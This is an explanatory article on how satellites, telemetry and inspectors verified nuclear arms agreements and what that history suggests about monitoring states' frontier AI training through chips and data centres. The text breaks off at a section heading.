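# Secret and civilian AI development: what satellites and intelligence agencies can and cannot monitor

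## What did intelligence agencies watch in nuclear arms control?

In nuclear arms control, states agree to limit the nuclear weapons they build, test or deploy. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, and the last treaty in that line, between the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026. In the years between, each government checked the other's compliance largely from outside the other's territory, using its own satellites, radar, radio receivers and seismic sensors, which diplomats call national technical means. Governments and researchers now discuss agreements on advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and they often start with the nuclear record when they ask what one state could learn about another's AI work without its help.

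Specialists distinguish monitoring from verification. *Public and National Technical Means in the Digital Age* (Ulrich, Bidwell and colleagues) defines monitoring as gathering information that bears on compliance, and verification as the policy judgement about whether a party complies and how much any breach matters. For example, an analyst monitors by counting new missile silos in a photograph, and a government verifies by deciding whether the count breaks a treaty. According to the same article, negotiators deliberately never listed what "national technical means" included, which left both sides free to use new methods. Everyone understood that satellite photography was a large part of it, but American officials in 1972 worried that discussing it openly would disturb Moscow.

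### The test-ban talks of 1963

The limits of remote sensing were clear well before the first missile treaty. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Underground explosions shake the earth much as earthquakes do, and seismologists could not always tell them apart. On-site inspectors could have settled doubtful cases, but they might also have spied on the host country. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three inspections a year, while the United States asked for seven.

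No seismologist had derived either number, as *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out. Each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government should accept. An example with invented figures shows why seismology could not settle the question. Suppose seismologists fail to classify 50 tremors in a year, and one of them was a bomb. Inspectors who choose sites at random would have a 6 per cent chance (3/50) of finding it under the Soviet offer of three inspections, and a 14 per cent chance (7/50) under the American offer of seven. Better clues about where to look would raise both chances. Whether either is high enough depends on what risk of exposure would deter a cheat and how much harm one secret test would do.

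The talks produced no comprehensive ban. The treaty the two governments signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that would have required inspectors.

Daley takes a related case from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. A state can muffle an underground nuclear explosion by setting it off inside a large cavity, but whether this would work in practice depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces an evader would leave. Opponents of a test ban chose the assumptions most favourable to cheating and called the ban unverifiable, while supporters stressed how hard the method would be to carry out and what would follow if it failed. The argument continued even after instruments improved. In the late 1990s, critics of the later comprehensive test-ban treaty held that its sensor network could not reliably detect explosions below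 one kiloton. Supporters pointed to a tremor near Russia's Arctic test site in August 1997. It was at first suspected to be a nuclear test, but the network helped to locate it offshore and identify it as an earthquake. An explosion of the same magnitude would have had a yield below a tenth of a kiloton.

### Counting launchers from orbit

Negotiators looked for missile limits that each side could check without entering the other's country, and a State Department account reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* describes intensive research to that end. The first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) ended in Moscow on 26 May 1972 with two agreements. The *Interim Agreement* (1972) barred both sides from starting to build more fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after 1 July of that year, and capped launchers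 on submarines. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, restricted defences against such missiles.

The freeze applied to launchers. A spare missile can be stored in a warehouse, and a warhead is smaller still, but a silo is a concrete shaft in the ground. To build one, workers have to dig a deep pit, pour concrete, bring heavy equipment over a new road and fit a massive door. This takes many months, and a satellite passes over repeatedly in that time, so one cloudy day matters little. An analyst can compare each photograph with the last to find the disturbed ground, then follow the site until the door is on. Because the silo can't move, the analyst can list its coordinates and confirm them on later passes. Each side had between one and two thousand of these launchers, few enough to list this way. Farms, mines and factories don't need such shafts,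 so analysts seldom had to wonder what one was for.

Slow construction also gave intelligence agencies a margin for error. Missing one silo among a thousand would hardly have changed the military balance, and a government that wanted several hundred more would have had to build them at several hundred sites that satellites could photograph.

Satellite cameras were good enough for this work by 1972. Pabian (2015) reports in *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology* that the resolution (the smallest spacing at which an analyst can separate two features) of the American CORONA satellites improved from 12 metres to 1.5 metres by the time the programme ended that year. The KH-7 and KH-8 satellites, a separate American series, had a resolution finer than 61 centimetres, and a KH-7 photographed China's nuclear test site in December 1966. Interpreters examined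 the film on light tables through stereo-microscopes, and model-makers sometimes built models of the sites by hand to help officials understand what the interpreters had found.

Other targets were much harder. Pabian quotes a CIA journal article that describes the Soviet nuclear programme, meaning the plants and laboratories behind the weapons, as an "exceptionally hard target". Analysts located critical parts of it in overhead photographs, but Soviet deception and the lack of reliable sources on the ground left significant gaps in what American intelligence knew about the activity inside. Mobile missiles were also hard to monitor. In 1972 the American delegation wanted to ban mobile land-based ICBMs, but it dropped the demand to get the *Interim Agreement* and instead stated that it would consider their deployment inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. Submarines are hidden at sea,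 but they are built in a few shipyards and return to a few berths. The delegation put on record that it was particularly concerned about covers over those places.

### The bargain about spying

The *Interim Agreement* (Article V) and the ABM Treaty (Article XII), both signed in 1972, contain the same three monitoring clauses. Each side agreed to use its national technical means in line with international law, not to interfere with the other's, and not to impede the other's checking through deliberate concealment. The concealment clause exempted existing practices in construction, assembly, conversion and overhaul, so a shipyard that already worked under a roof could continue to do so. The two governments also set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where officials could raise ambiguous findings, volunteer information and discuss unintended interference. According to the American physicist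 Garwin and the Soviet physicist Sagdeev, the ABM Treaty set the precedent of openly accepting national technical means and banning interference with them.

These clauses protected each side's ability to photograph the other by satellite but gave neither a right to look indoors, so negotiators based the limits on features visible from outside. The ABM Treaty allowed each side at most 100 launchers in each of two areas with a radius of 150 kilometres, and a 1974 protocol cut the areas to one. The treaty also required new early-warning radars to stand on the edge of the country and face outward, where they would be of little use for guiding a nationwide defence. The parties to the Interim Agreement promised not to enlarge silos significantly, which they interpreted as an increase of more than 10 to 15 per cent.

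SALT II, formally the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, took this approach further. The two sides signed it in 1979, but the US Senate never ratified it. Under the treaty, a silo's internal volume could grow by at most 32 per cent, the increase from making its shaft 15 per cent wider (1.15² ≈ 1.32). Bombers could be removed from the count only if they had "functionally related observable differences" from aircraft able to do a heavy bomber's job.

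### What a missile test gave away

Analysts recorded radio signals from missile flight tests to work out what a missile could carry, because they could tell little about this from a photograph of its silo. A missile under test transmits its speed, engine state and other readings, called telemetry, to engineers on the ground. The other side's ships, aircraft and ground stations could record these signals too.

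The most valuable result was throw-weight, roughly the useful load that a missile can send towards its targets. SALT II negotiators defined it as the combined weight of the re-entry vehicles (the casings that bring warheads back through the atmosphere), the mechanism that aims and releases them, and any decoys or other aids against defences. Above the atmosphere, an accelerometer on the missile measures the engine's thrust divided by the missile's mass, a = T/m, so m = T/a. If the accelerometer on a hypothetical last stage with 200,000 newtons of thrust reads 50 metres per second squared just before the fuel runs out, the mass at that moment is 4,000 kilograms. If the empty stage accounts for 1,000 kilograms, the throw-weight is about 3,000 kilograms. In practice, analysts had to estimate the thrust from other readings, and they compared their results with radar and optical tracking.

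Tests also helped with counting warheads, because satellites could not see how many were under a missile's nose cone. The SALT II negotiators recorded the largest number of re-entry vehicles each side had tested on each type of missile, and barred tests that released more. For the American Minuteman III the figure was seven, although the United States had never deployed it with more than three. The treaty also counted an ICBM as a new type if its throw-weight differed by more than five per cent from that of missiles already tested. This rule would have been hard to enforce without telemetry.

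All of this relied on signals that the tester could encrypt. The *Interim Agreement* does not mention telemetry, though some later accounts read its ban on concealment as covering encryption. The two sides disputed the issue during SALT II. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, an American critic of the treaty recalls a "Catch 22" of December 1978: Soviet negotiators would not encrypt information that the agreement's provisions covered, but they kept some of the information the Americans wanted out of those provisions. His account is from memory and may be biased by his opposition to the treaty, but the difficulty he describes is real, because a party that can define which data are relevant can lawfully hide the rest.

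Under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 (START I), the two sides openly shared nearly all telemetry, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. To make the recordings decodable, START-era rules archived by the Federation of American Scientists also required each side to hand over the position of every bit, the encoding algorithms, and the factors that convert signals into physical values.

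### Declarations and inspectors

The START treaties added two things that satellites cannot supply: the other side's own figures and inspectors to check them on site. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018) describes an extensive database of the locations, numbers and technical characteristics of treaty-limited weapons, with exhibitions and inspections used to confirm the data. New START, which entered into force between the United States and Russia in February 2011, allowed 18 inspections a year. The U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) divides them into ten at sites with both deployed and non-deployed systems ("Type One") and eight at sites with only non-deployed systems ("Type Two").

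On a Type One visit, the inspectors could pick one missile at short notice and count its warheads. According to the Arms Control Association, the hosts could cover the re-entry vehicles as long as the inspectors could still count them. The inspectors therefore learned the number of warheads but nothing about their design. Because the inspectors chose the missile, any false entry in the database might be exposed.

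Supporters and critics disputed whether 18 inspections were enough, given that START I had allowed 28. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation defended the lower number by quoting Admiral Mullen, who said there were "almost twice as many inspections per facility" as before. A simple count shows a smaller gain, from 0.40 inspections per site (28 for 70 sites) to 0.51 (18 for 35 sites). Mullen's ratio holds if each Type One inspection counts as two, because it did the work of two START I inspections. The dispute resembles the one of 1963, but far more agreed information was available this time. By 2020 inspectors had made 328 visits and the two governments had exchanged 19,852 notifications of launcher movements and activities, or five to six a day, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*.

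### What ended with New START

Monitoring under New START stopped well before the treaty ended. Inspections paused in 2020 because of the pandemic, and the total number of inspections was still 328 in the Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance* (2021). In its *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025), the U.S. State Department accuses Russia of failing to facilitate inspections since 2022. In February 2023, Russia announced that it was suspending the treaty, and it stopped providing notifications, data updates and telemetry. The United States responded by withholding its own data and inspections, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*.

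When New START expired on 5 February 2026, it ended the legal duty to resume any of this. It also ended the limits of 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed launchers and 800 launchers in total on each side. Russia had offered to respect the limits informally for another year, without verification. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that Washington never formally replied, but that the Russian foreign minister still promised restraint as long as the United States stayed within the same limits.

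Satellites keep working without a treaty. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, gives a useful measure of what they and other national technical means can do alone. Without inspectors, American officials judged that Russia had engaged in no large-scale activity above the limits after 2023, but that it may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. That result is impressive, but it is imprecise about warhead numbers, which inspectors used to count. Both countries could add warheads to missiles already in place with little change in the number of silos. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that a maximum effort of this kind, bombers included, could nearly double both arsenals.

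Diplomacy has not filled the gap. In October 2026 the Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Садитесь, тройка!*, listed only a few Cold War agreements still in force, which aim to prevent miscalculation and set no ceilings on weapons. On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reported that their joint statement contained no steps towards limits, and Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) said they had set no timetable.

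### Silo fields in the Chinese desert

China has accepted no numerical limits on its arsenal, so outsiders must count its silos without its cooperation. In summer 2021, researchers at the Federation of American Scientists found more than 100 suspected missile silos under construction in western China, weeks after another silo field was discovered. They used pictures from Planet, a company with more than 200 satellites, and needed no security clearance. US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, then all but confirmed the find in public. The political scientists Theo Milonopoulos and Erik Lin-Greenberg, writing in Good Authority, thought the command had probably known about the silos for some time and kept quiet to protect its own sources.

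The find shows that satellite imagery still works well for spotting missile silos, now even for private analysts. But the analysts could not tell how many of the silos would hold missiles. James Acton, a nuclear weapons expert, suggested that China might be playing a "shell game", moving a smaller number of missiles among many silos to confuse anyone who tried to target them.

Analysts do worse with buildings that look like ordinary ones. Pabian lists several mistakes. For example, analysts suspected that a cotton mill in Syria was a uranium-enrichment plant, and that the foundation of a round hotel in Iran was for a reactor.

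### The vocabulary of AI

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. During training, computers automatically adjust these numbers step by step as they process text, images or other data. Inference is running the finished model to do work, such as answering a question or writing software. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability reached so far.

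Training and inference both take compute, or processing work. Engineers count it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. AI chips perform enormous numbers of these operations in parallel. Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centres, buildings that supply electricity, cooling and network connections.

Daley thinks monitoring training compute is defensible for now, because a large training run needs chips, power and coordination, and can leave evidence before the model is complete. He also names two difficulties that missile silos did not present. The same chips may be used for permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Developers can also sometimes get new abilities from an existing model by using more compute for inference, which leaves no new training run to detect.

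## Why is civilian technology harder to monitor than weapons?

Missile silos have no civilian use, but chatbot developers, drug companies and armies can all use the same AI chips. Specialists call a technology dual use if it has both civilian and military applications. Being dual use explains little about why a technology is hard to monitor, since almost everything that states have agreed to limit is dual use. Governments have signed treaties on long-range missiles and battleships, even though rockets also launch satellites and shipyards also build ferries.

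In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe replace the label "dual use" with two measures. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. States need more monitoring when the two uses are hard to tell apart. They have more to lose from each inspection when the technology is highly integrated, because inspectors might learn about more than what they came to inspect. If a technology has both problems, negotiators can find few terms that states would accept.

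### How the two measures work

Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability by four attributes: physical properties, development pathway, deployment and speed of conversion. Physical properties are the simplest to check. A battleship has heavy armour and large guns that no freighter carries, while a dangerous microbe is too small to see and may have peaceful uses. The development pathway matters because military and civilian products may share equipment until late in the process or use different equipment from the start. Deployment can distinguish machines that share a technology. In the 1970s, American and Soviet civilian rockets stood above ground at well-known launch centres, while military missiles sat in silos at isolated ranges. The speed of conversion determines how long outsiders have to notice a change. If a car factory needs two years to switch to tanks, photographs taken every few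 months will reveal it, but a two-week switch may be over before the next photograph.

Integration here means how many tasks a technology performs and how cheaply people can adopt it, graded separately for military and civilian use. Armies use artillery for many purposes, but civilians use it for little except avalanche control. Inspectors of a widely used technology may learn too much because other weapons rely on the same parts or are kept in the same building. An inspector who visits a commercial drone factory to check that it makes no armed drones would also learn how many military drones the country could build in a war, which buildings an enemy should bomb to prevent that, and how the company designs its power systems. By contrast, an inspector in a nuclear power station learns very little about the country's tanks.

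### The price of being inspected

A government could remove most doubt by opening every door to inspectors, and yet governments rarely do. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain this with a model of two states, one of which might arm in secret. The other state can offer it better terms in their disputes as a reward for restraint, and withdraw the offer if it discovers cheating. In any period, secret arming costs the cheat k and succeeds with probability λ, at which point everyone can see the new weapons. If it has not yet succeeded, the watching state discovers it with probability τ. Let G be how much better off the cheat is with the new weapons than if the deal collapses without them. Let S be what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war, which is also the largest reward the watching state can afford. Leaving aside the discounting of future gains,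 the deal can hold if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the chance that the arming comes to light, multiplied by the reward the cheat would lose. The right side is what the cheat expects to gain, minus the cost. With the invented values λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 60 and k = 1, the right side is 5 and the left side is 1 + 9τ, so the watching state needs at least a 44 per cent chance of catching an attempt in each period. For a more decisive weapon, with G = 80, it needs at least 67 per cent. Coe and Vaynman likewise expect a total ban on nuclear weapons to need closer monitoring than a cap of a hundred, because a few extra bombs would matter less under the cap.

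When military technology looks civilian, violations are harder to detect, because a satellite may photograph the right building without giving analysts any reason to suspect it. Suppose a deal requires a 44 per cent chance of detection, and a state's own satellites and spies give it only 20 per cent. Inspectors have to supply the rest, but they also see how well the host guards its bases and how much ammunition it has. Beyond some level of access, the watching state would gain more by exploiting this knowledge in a war or an arms race than by keeping the deal. If the host can safely allow only enough access for a 40 per cent chance of detection, there will be no deal, although both sides would be better off with one.

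Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspections revealed nothing of military value, some level of monitoring would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. In their view, hidden cheating alone cannot explain why arms control is rare, and the obstacle is what else the inspectors would learn.

Between the world wars, the naval treaties of Washington (1922) and London (1930) limited large warships without any inspections. The British Admiralty saw no need for inspections because battleships took years to build and nobody could build one in secret. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, and Britain refused to admit any. Its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and ministers feared that France would stop relying on Britain's promise of protection if it found out.

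The two superpowers later found a way to make inspections less revealing. In the early 1980s, American negotiators proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, but then realised they could not accept such visits to their own factories. According to Coe and Vaynman, the 1987 treaty became possible after the United States proposed to monitor a single production plant, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of other missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes another device used under the treaty, a radiation detector for two missiles that looked identical from outside. Only one was banned, and inspectors could identify it by the neutrons it emitted, because the two carried different arrangements of warheads.

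### Twenty-four technologies

To test their theory, Vaynman and Volpe tried to examine every technology that states have used as a distinct weapon or weapon platform since the industrial revolution. They compared existing lists of technologies and checked the result against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010, which gave them 24 technologies. Some changed character over time, so they split the 24 into 29 episodes. They graded each episode high or low on both measures and studied whether states had reached an agreement and, if so, how they monitored it. The outcomes below are counted from their results.

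| Distinguishability | Integration | What the theory predicts | Episodes | Episodes with an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Few obstacles | 2 | 2 |
| High | High | Limits with no inspections, or restricted ones | 16 | 16 (3 imposed on defeated states) |
| Low | Low | Intrusive inspections, or rules on a narrow range of activities | 6 | 3 |
| Low | High | A "dead zone" with almost no workable agreement | 5 | 1 (without verification) |

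States reached some agreement in all 18 episodes in which outsiders could easily tell military from civilian use, but in only 4 of the other 11. Integration mostly affected how states monitored the agreements. For conventional weapons such as aircraft, ships and artillery, governments relied on their own intelligence or, as in the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, restricted where and when inspectors could go.

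Long-range missiles became easier to distinguish from space rockets between the early 1960s and 1971. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles in 1964, American intelligence had already located the main Soviet space facilities. But the space and missile programmes used the same boosters and launch sites, as American analysts had noted in a 1962 estimate. The United States therefore asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By 1971, space rockets had grown larger and still flew from open pads, while missiles had moved into silos, so American analysts could easily tell them apart. The United States then stopped asking for inspections, and the first missile agreements followed.

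Coe and Vaynman instead credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the 1971 estimate pointed to differences between the rockets and had little to do with better cameras. Monitoring probably depended on both. A distinctive silo doesn't help a foreign government that cannot photograph it, and a sharper photograph of a shared launch pad would still not have shown whether the rocket on it was a weapon.

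Civilian and military space technology became harder to tell apart over time. In the 1960s, American analysts could generally distinguish Soviet scientific satellites from anything that might carry a bomb. By the late 1970s, both sides were building spacecraft that could approach a satellite to repair or wreck it, and armies and companies depended on satellites for many purposes. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in a ban. The Americans insisted it was a civilian vehicle but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify this. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that the inspections it would require could expose too much.

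Nuclear technology is a more hopeful precedent because, although its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, it is separate from most other activities. A plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. An American official argued in 1967 that states could often locate nuclear plants by themselves, but that "what goes on in those facilities is usually impossible to determine without inspection". West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal nuclear know-how, but raised no concern about secrets outside the nuclear industry. Inspections could also reduce the risk of a Soviet attack by showing that West Germany was not building a bomb. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons accepted international inspectors.

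### How strong is the evidence?

Vaynman and Volpe count 23 of their 29 episodes as strong support for their theory, one as moderate support, five as neutral and none as contradicting it. That is a good record, but they designed the measures and graded the episodes themselves, and some of the grades are open to question. For example, they count the absence of an agreement to limit motor vehicles as strong support, though their summary doesn't mention any discussion of such limits.

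A single grade for a broad category over a century can also hide a period when civilian and military versions were hard to separate. Vaynman and Volpe grade fixed-wing aircraft as highly distinguishable for the whole period from 1903 to 2020. But Coe and Vaynman quote British officials of the 1920s on the "narrow line between commercial and military aviation", and they explain the failure of air limits partly by how quickly factories could switch from one to the other.

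Chemicals and modern biotechnology are the cases in Vaynman and Volpe's study that matter most for AI. They rate both as little used by the military, widely used by civilians, and hard to sort into military and civilian uses. Yet the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has intrusive inspections and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has none. They attribute the difference to how much each industry had to hide. Chemical companies used mature processes, were already heavily regulated and had few secrets that would help a competitor. Biotechnology companies were still making discoveries and fought to protect them. This explanation is plausible, but they needed it to decide which of their theory's predictions applied, so these two cases test the theory less well than the others do.

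Technology is also only one influence on whether states agree, as they acknowledge. According to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's 2026 book, *Enemies in Agreement*, the uncertainty that follows a change of leader or social unrest can make an arms control agreement possible.

### Weapons work under civilian cover

After the First World War, the victors sent inspectors into Germany to stop it from rearming. The country had about 7,000 factories, many of which could make both civilian and military goods. The inspectors had orders to separate general machinery from machinery meant for weapons, but often could not, so they made repeated surprise visits. One company still produced artillery under the guise of railway development. Coe and Vaynman nevertheless consider the inspections effective, because British and French officials thought so at the time. The inspections could have missed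 a few guns and still been effective, since a whole army is much harder to hide. But Germany accepted the inspections only because it had lost the war.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union signed in 1972, had no inspectors. Negotiators had left out verification because Moscow would not have accepted on-site visits. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons because it thought they had little military value, and it assumed that the Soviet Union had little reason to cheat. Soon after signing, the Soviet government created Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that made vaccines and other medical products. It employed tens of thousands of people, and its institutes secretly turned anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons.

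Satellites could photograph the Soviet biological weapons institutes, and some looked suspicious. But a vaccine plant also needs fermenters, sealed rooms and cold stores, so photographs could not show which product the staff were making, and the decisive evidence came from people. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. American and British experts toured four sites in January 1991 and saw equipment that suggested weapons work, though their hosts denied it. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had continued after the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States the same year and gave a fuller account.

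About fifteen years passed before a senior insider revealed the programme. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that no treaty might have been better than one with such compliance problems. That depends on whether the treaty had other benefits, such as discouraging other countries from starting programmes. The main lesson for monitoring is that the organisation's size did little to help monitors, because Biopreparat's cover story explained all of its dozens of large buildings and its huge staff.

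### Iraq: missed, then imagined

Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon while hiding its progress. One of its main sites, Tarmiya, was visible to satellites. Iraqi engineers were installing large electromagnets there to separate uranium isotopes, but the plant had no security fence of its own and drew its power through buried cables, and American analysts did not recognise it as a nuclear site. Inspectors worked out its purpose after the war. Even with inspectors in the country, Iraq continued to hide parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological weapons programme. Coe and Vaynman note that these came to light only in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute.

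American agencies remembered these failures when they concluded in 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. Coe and Vaynman report that this judgement rested almost entirely on presumption. Iraq was known to be good at hiding things, so the lack of direct evidence did not surprise analysts.

An example with invented figures shows how such reasoning goes wrong. Suppose analysts are 80 per cent sure that a secret programme exists. If they would have a 90 per cent chance of finding it if it existed, finding nothing should reduce their confidence to 29 per cent. But if they believe the other side is so good at concealment that they would have only a 20 per cent chance, finding nothing leaves them 76 per cent sure. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but in the second an innocent country has almost no way to clear itself, and the conclusion depends almost entirely on the analysts'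 starting guess.

Satellite pictures reinforced the mistaken belief that Iraq had chemical weapons. Analysts took certain tanker trucks near Iraqi depots as a sign that these weapons were being moved, although such trucks also had ordinary uses. They also reported rising activity at suspect sites, but the American commission that reviewed the failure in 2005 found that satellites had been photographing those sites more often, so analysts saw more trucks. UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no stockpiles, but the United States invaded the following March. Only the American-led search after the invasion established that Iraq had no such weapons and had suspended its programmes by 1996, with plans to revive them once sanctions ended.

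Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the inspectors to protect Saddam's life. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams while the United States was encouraging coups against him. The inspectors wanted to enter his palaces and question the security office that hid the weapons programmes, but that office also provided his bodyguards. American officials took his resistance as proof of guilt.

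Coe and Vaynman also claim that, without this conflict between transparency and security, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the war would not have happened. This is harder to establish. They infer that enough inspectors could have satisfied Washington from the success of the later search, which took place under military occupation. Investigators after the war also gave another motive for the obstruction, a wish to keep Iran unsure about Iraq's weapons, but Coe and Vaynman reject it. They are right on the narrower point that a government may have good reason to keep inspectors out of a building even if it is keeping its promises.

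### Iran: pictures, informants and dust

In Iran, an exile group's announcement, satellite images and inspections each revealed something different about the nuclear program. In August 2002 the exiled opposition group announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz. Satellites had already photographed large underground halls under construction there, and in December private analysts published commercial images and identified the site as a probable enrichment plant. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited in February 2003 and saw the centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. They later collected dust containing particles of highly enriched uranium, which Iran attributed to contamination on imported parts.

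The pattern was similar at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain near the city of Qom. Satellite images showed the tunnels, but tunnels can serve many purposes. American officials said they had followed the site for years and used several kinds of intelligence to establish what it was for. The American, British and French leaders revealed it in September 2009, days after Iran had told the IAEA about a new plant. Inspectors entered in October and confirmed that it was designed for about 3,000 centrifuges.

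Satellites cannot show how far a plant has enriched its uranium, and most of the work of making bomb material is already done by the time uranium is enriched enough for a power station. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power stations commonly use uranium enriched to 4 or 5 per cent, and bombs use about 90 per cent. If the plant's waste still contains 0.3 per cent of the isotope, roughly 69 per cent of the work is done at 4.5 per cent enrichment, and 98 per cent at 60 per cent enrichment. Inspectors can measure enrichment from samples, and in early 2023 they found particles enriched to 83.7 per cent at Fordow in Iran.

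After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA, which could then no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Satellite images showed the craters and the blocked tunnel entrances, but not whether the uranium was still inside.

Inspectors are also limited, because they normally go to sites the host country has declared. Other sources revealed Iran's sites at Natanz and Fordow. The Iranian case therefore supports using satellites to find and follow construction, people to explain what a suspicious site is for, and inspectors to measure what happens inside.

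### Where does AI fall?

Vaynman and Volpe did not grade AI because they excluded technologies that are only components, support systems or means of production, which states have had little desire to limit as weapons. They do rate semiconductors and high-performance computers in a brief illustration, and they describe both as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. The table below applies their attributes to frontier AI. The AI column is an inference from what Daley and Fujimoto and Benz report.

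| Attribute | Silo-based missiles | Uranium enrichment | Biotechnology | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical properties | Silos have no civilian use | Same centrifuges for fuel and bombs | Same microbes and fermenters for medicine and weapons | Large clusters of chips are visible installations; the chips and models look the same for any use |
| Development pathway | Separate from space rockets by about 1970 | Shared until the final weapon stage | Largely shared | Largely shared; defence contractors build on commercial models |
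| Deployment | Isolated silo fields | Few plants, separate from other industry | Laboratories and factories in many countries | Data centres that may serve civilian and military users together |
| Speed of conversion | Slow | Fast once enriched uranium is in stock | Fast for research, slower for usable weapons | Potentially very fast, since a user can give the same model a new task |
| Military integration | Low | Low | Low | High and rising |
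| Civilian integration | Low | Low | High | High |
| Cost of adoption | High | High | Falling | High for training, low for copying a finished model |

On most rows of the table, AI resembles biotechnology or is harder to monitor. Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control it to meet "insurmountable challenges". They think that any sign of military purpose will lie deep in a system's software, so inspectors would need access to its inner workings. But because so many weapons and products will use AI, states will fear that even limited access could expose other secrets. They suggest that restricting how states use AI may work better than restricting what AI they possess, though other states could then respond only after the damage was done.

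Fujimoto and Benz add a problem that would remain even if the host cooperated fully. In nuclear inspections, experts take physical measurements and can agree on what they mean. No comparable measurement can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. Researchers are trying to work out how models function from the numbers inside them, but their methods do not yet give conclusive answers that other experts would accept.

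Daley is more hopeful about monitoring AI hardware, which he places between missile silos and biotechnology. A large training run is far easier to spot than a fermenter, and the advanced chips it needs come from a concentrated supply chain. But he thinks monitoring could still expose secrets. A monitor might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the work itself to check how large a training run was. These could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computers, which sites serve its security agencies and how a leading AI company organises its research.

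The disagreement is partly about what a treaty would limit. Vaynman and Volpe ask whether outsiders can tell military AI from civilian AI, and the precedents suggest that they usually can't. Daley considers an agreement under which states declare every training run above a certain size, whatever its purpose. Monitors would then not need to know what a model is for, just as nuclear inspectors can measure enriched uranium without knowing what its owner intends to do with it. They would still have to tell one large training run from many smaller jobs on the same chips. This is difficult, but they may be able to do it with instruments that measure how the machines are working.

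Such a rule would do nothing about integration. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be easier to accept at sites that civilian companies run and that hold no military secrets, and some AI data centres may qualify. But AI companies are still making discoveries that competitors and foreign governments want, so they are more like the biotechnology companies that fought inspections than the chemical companies that accepted them.

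Daley's middle position also depends on scale. Fujimoto and Benz point out that advances in AI can come from small laboratories, and Daley warns that developers may find ways to get the same abilities from less computation. If a few hundred chips in an ordinary office building became enough to train a dangerous model, satellite images would reveal as little as they did at a vaccine plant.

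## What can satellites see of an AI data centre?

OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, will cover more land than 450 football pitches and need as much electricity as the population of Seattle. It will take a few thousand construction workers about two years to build, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that collects data on the AI industry. Satellites can photograph a project of this size many times before it opens, as they did with missile silos. Analysts could count missile launchers by counting silos, but AI chips sit indoors, so analysts have to estimate their number from the power and cooling equipment outside.

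### The parts of a site

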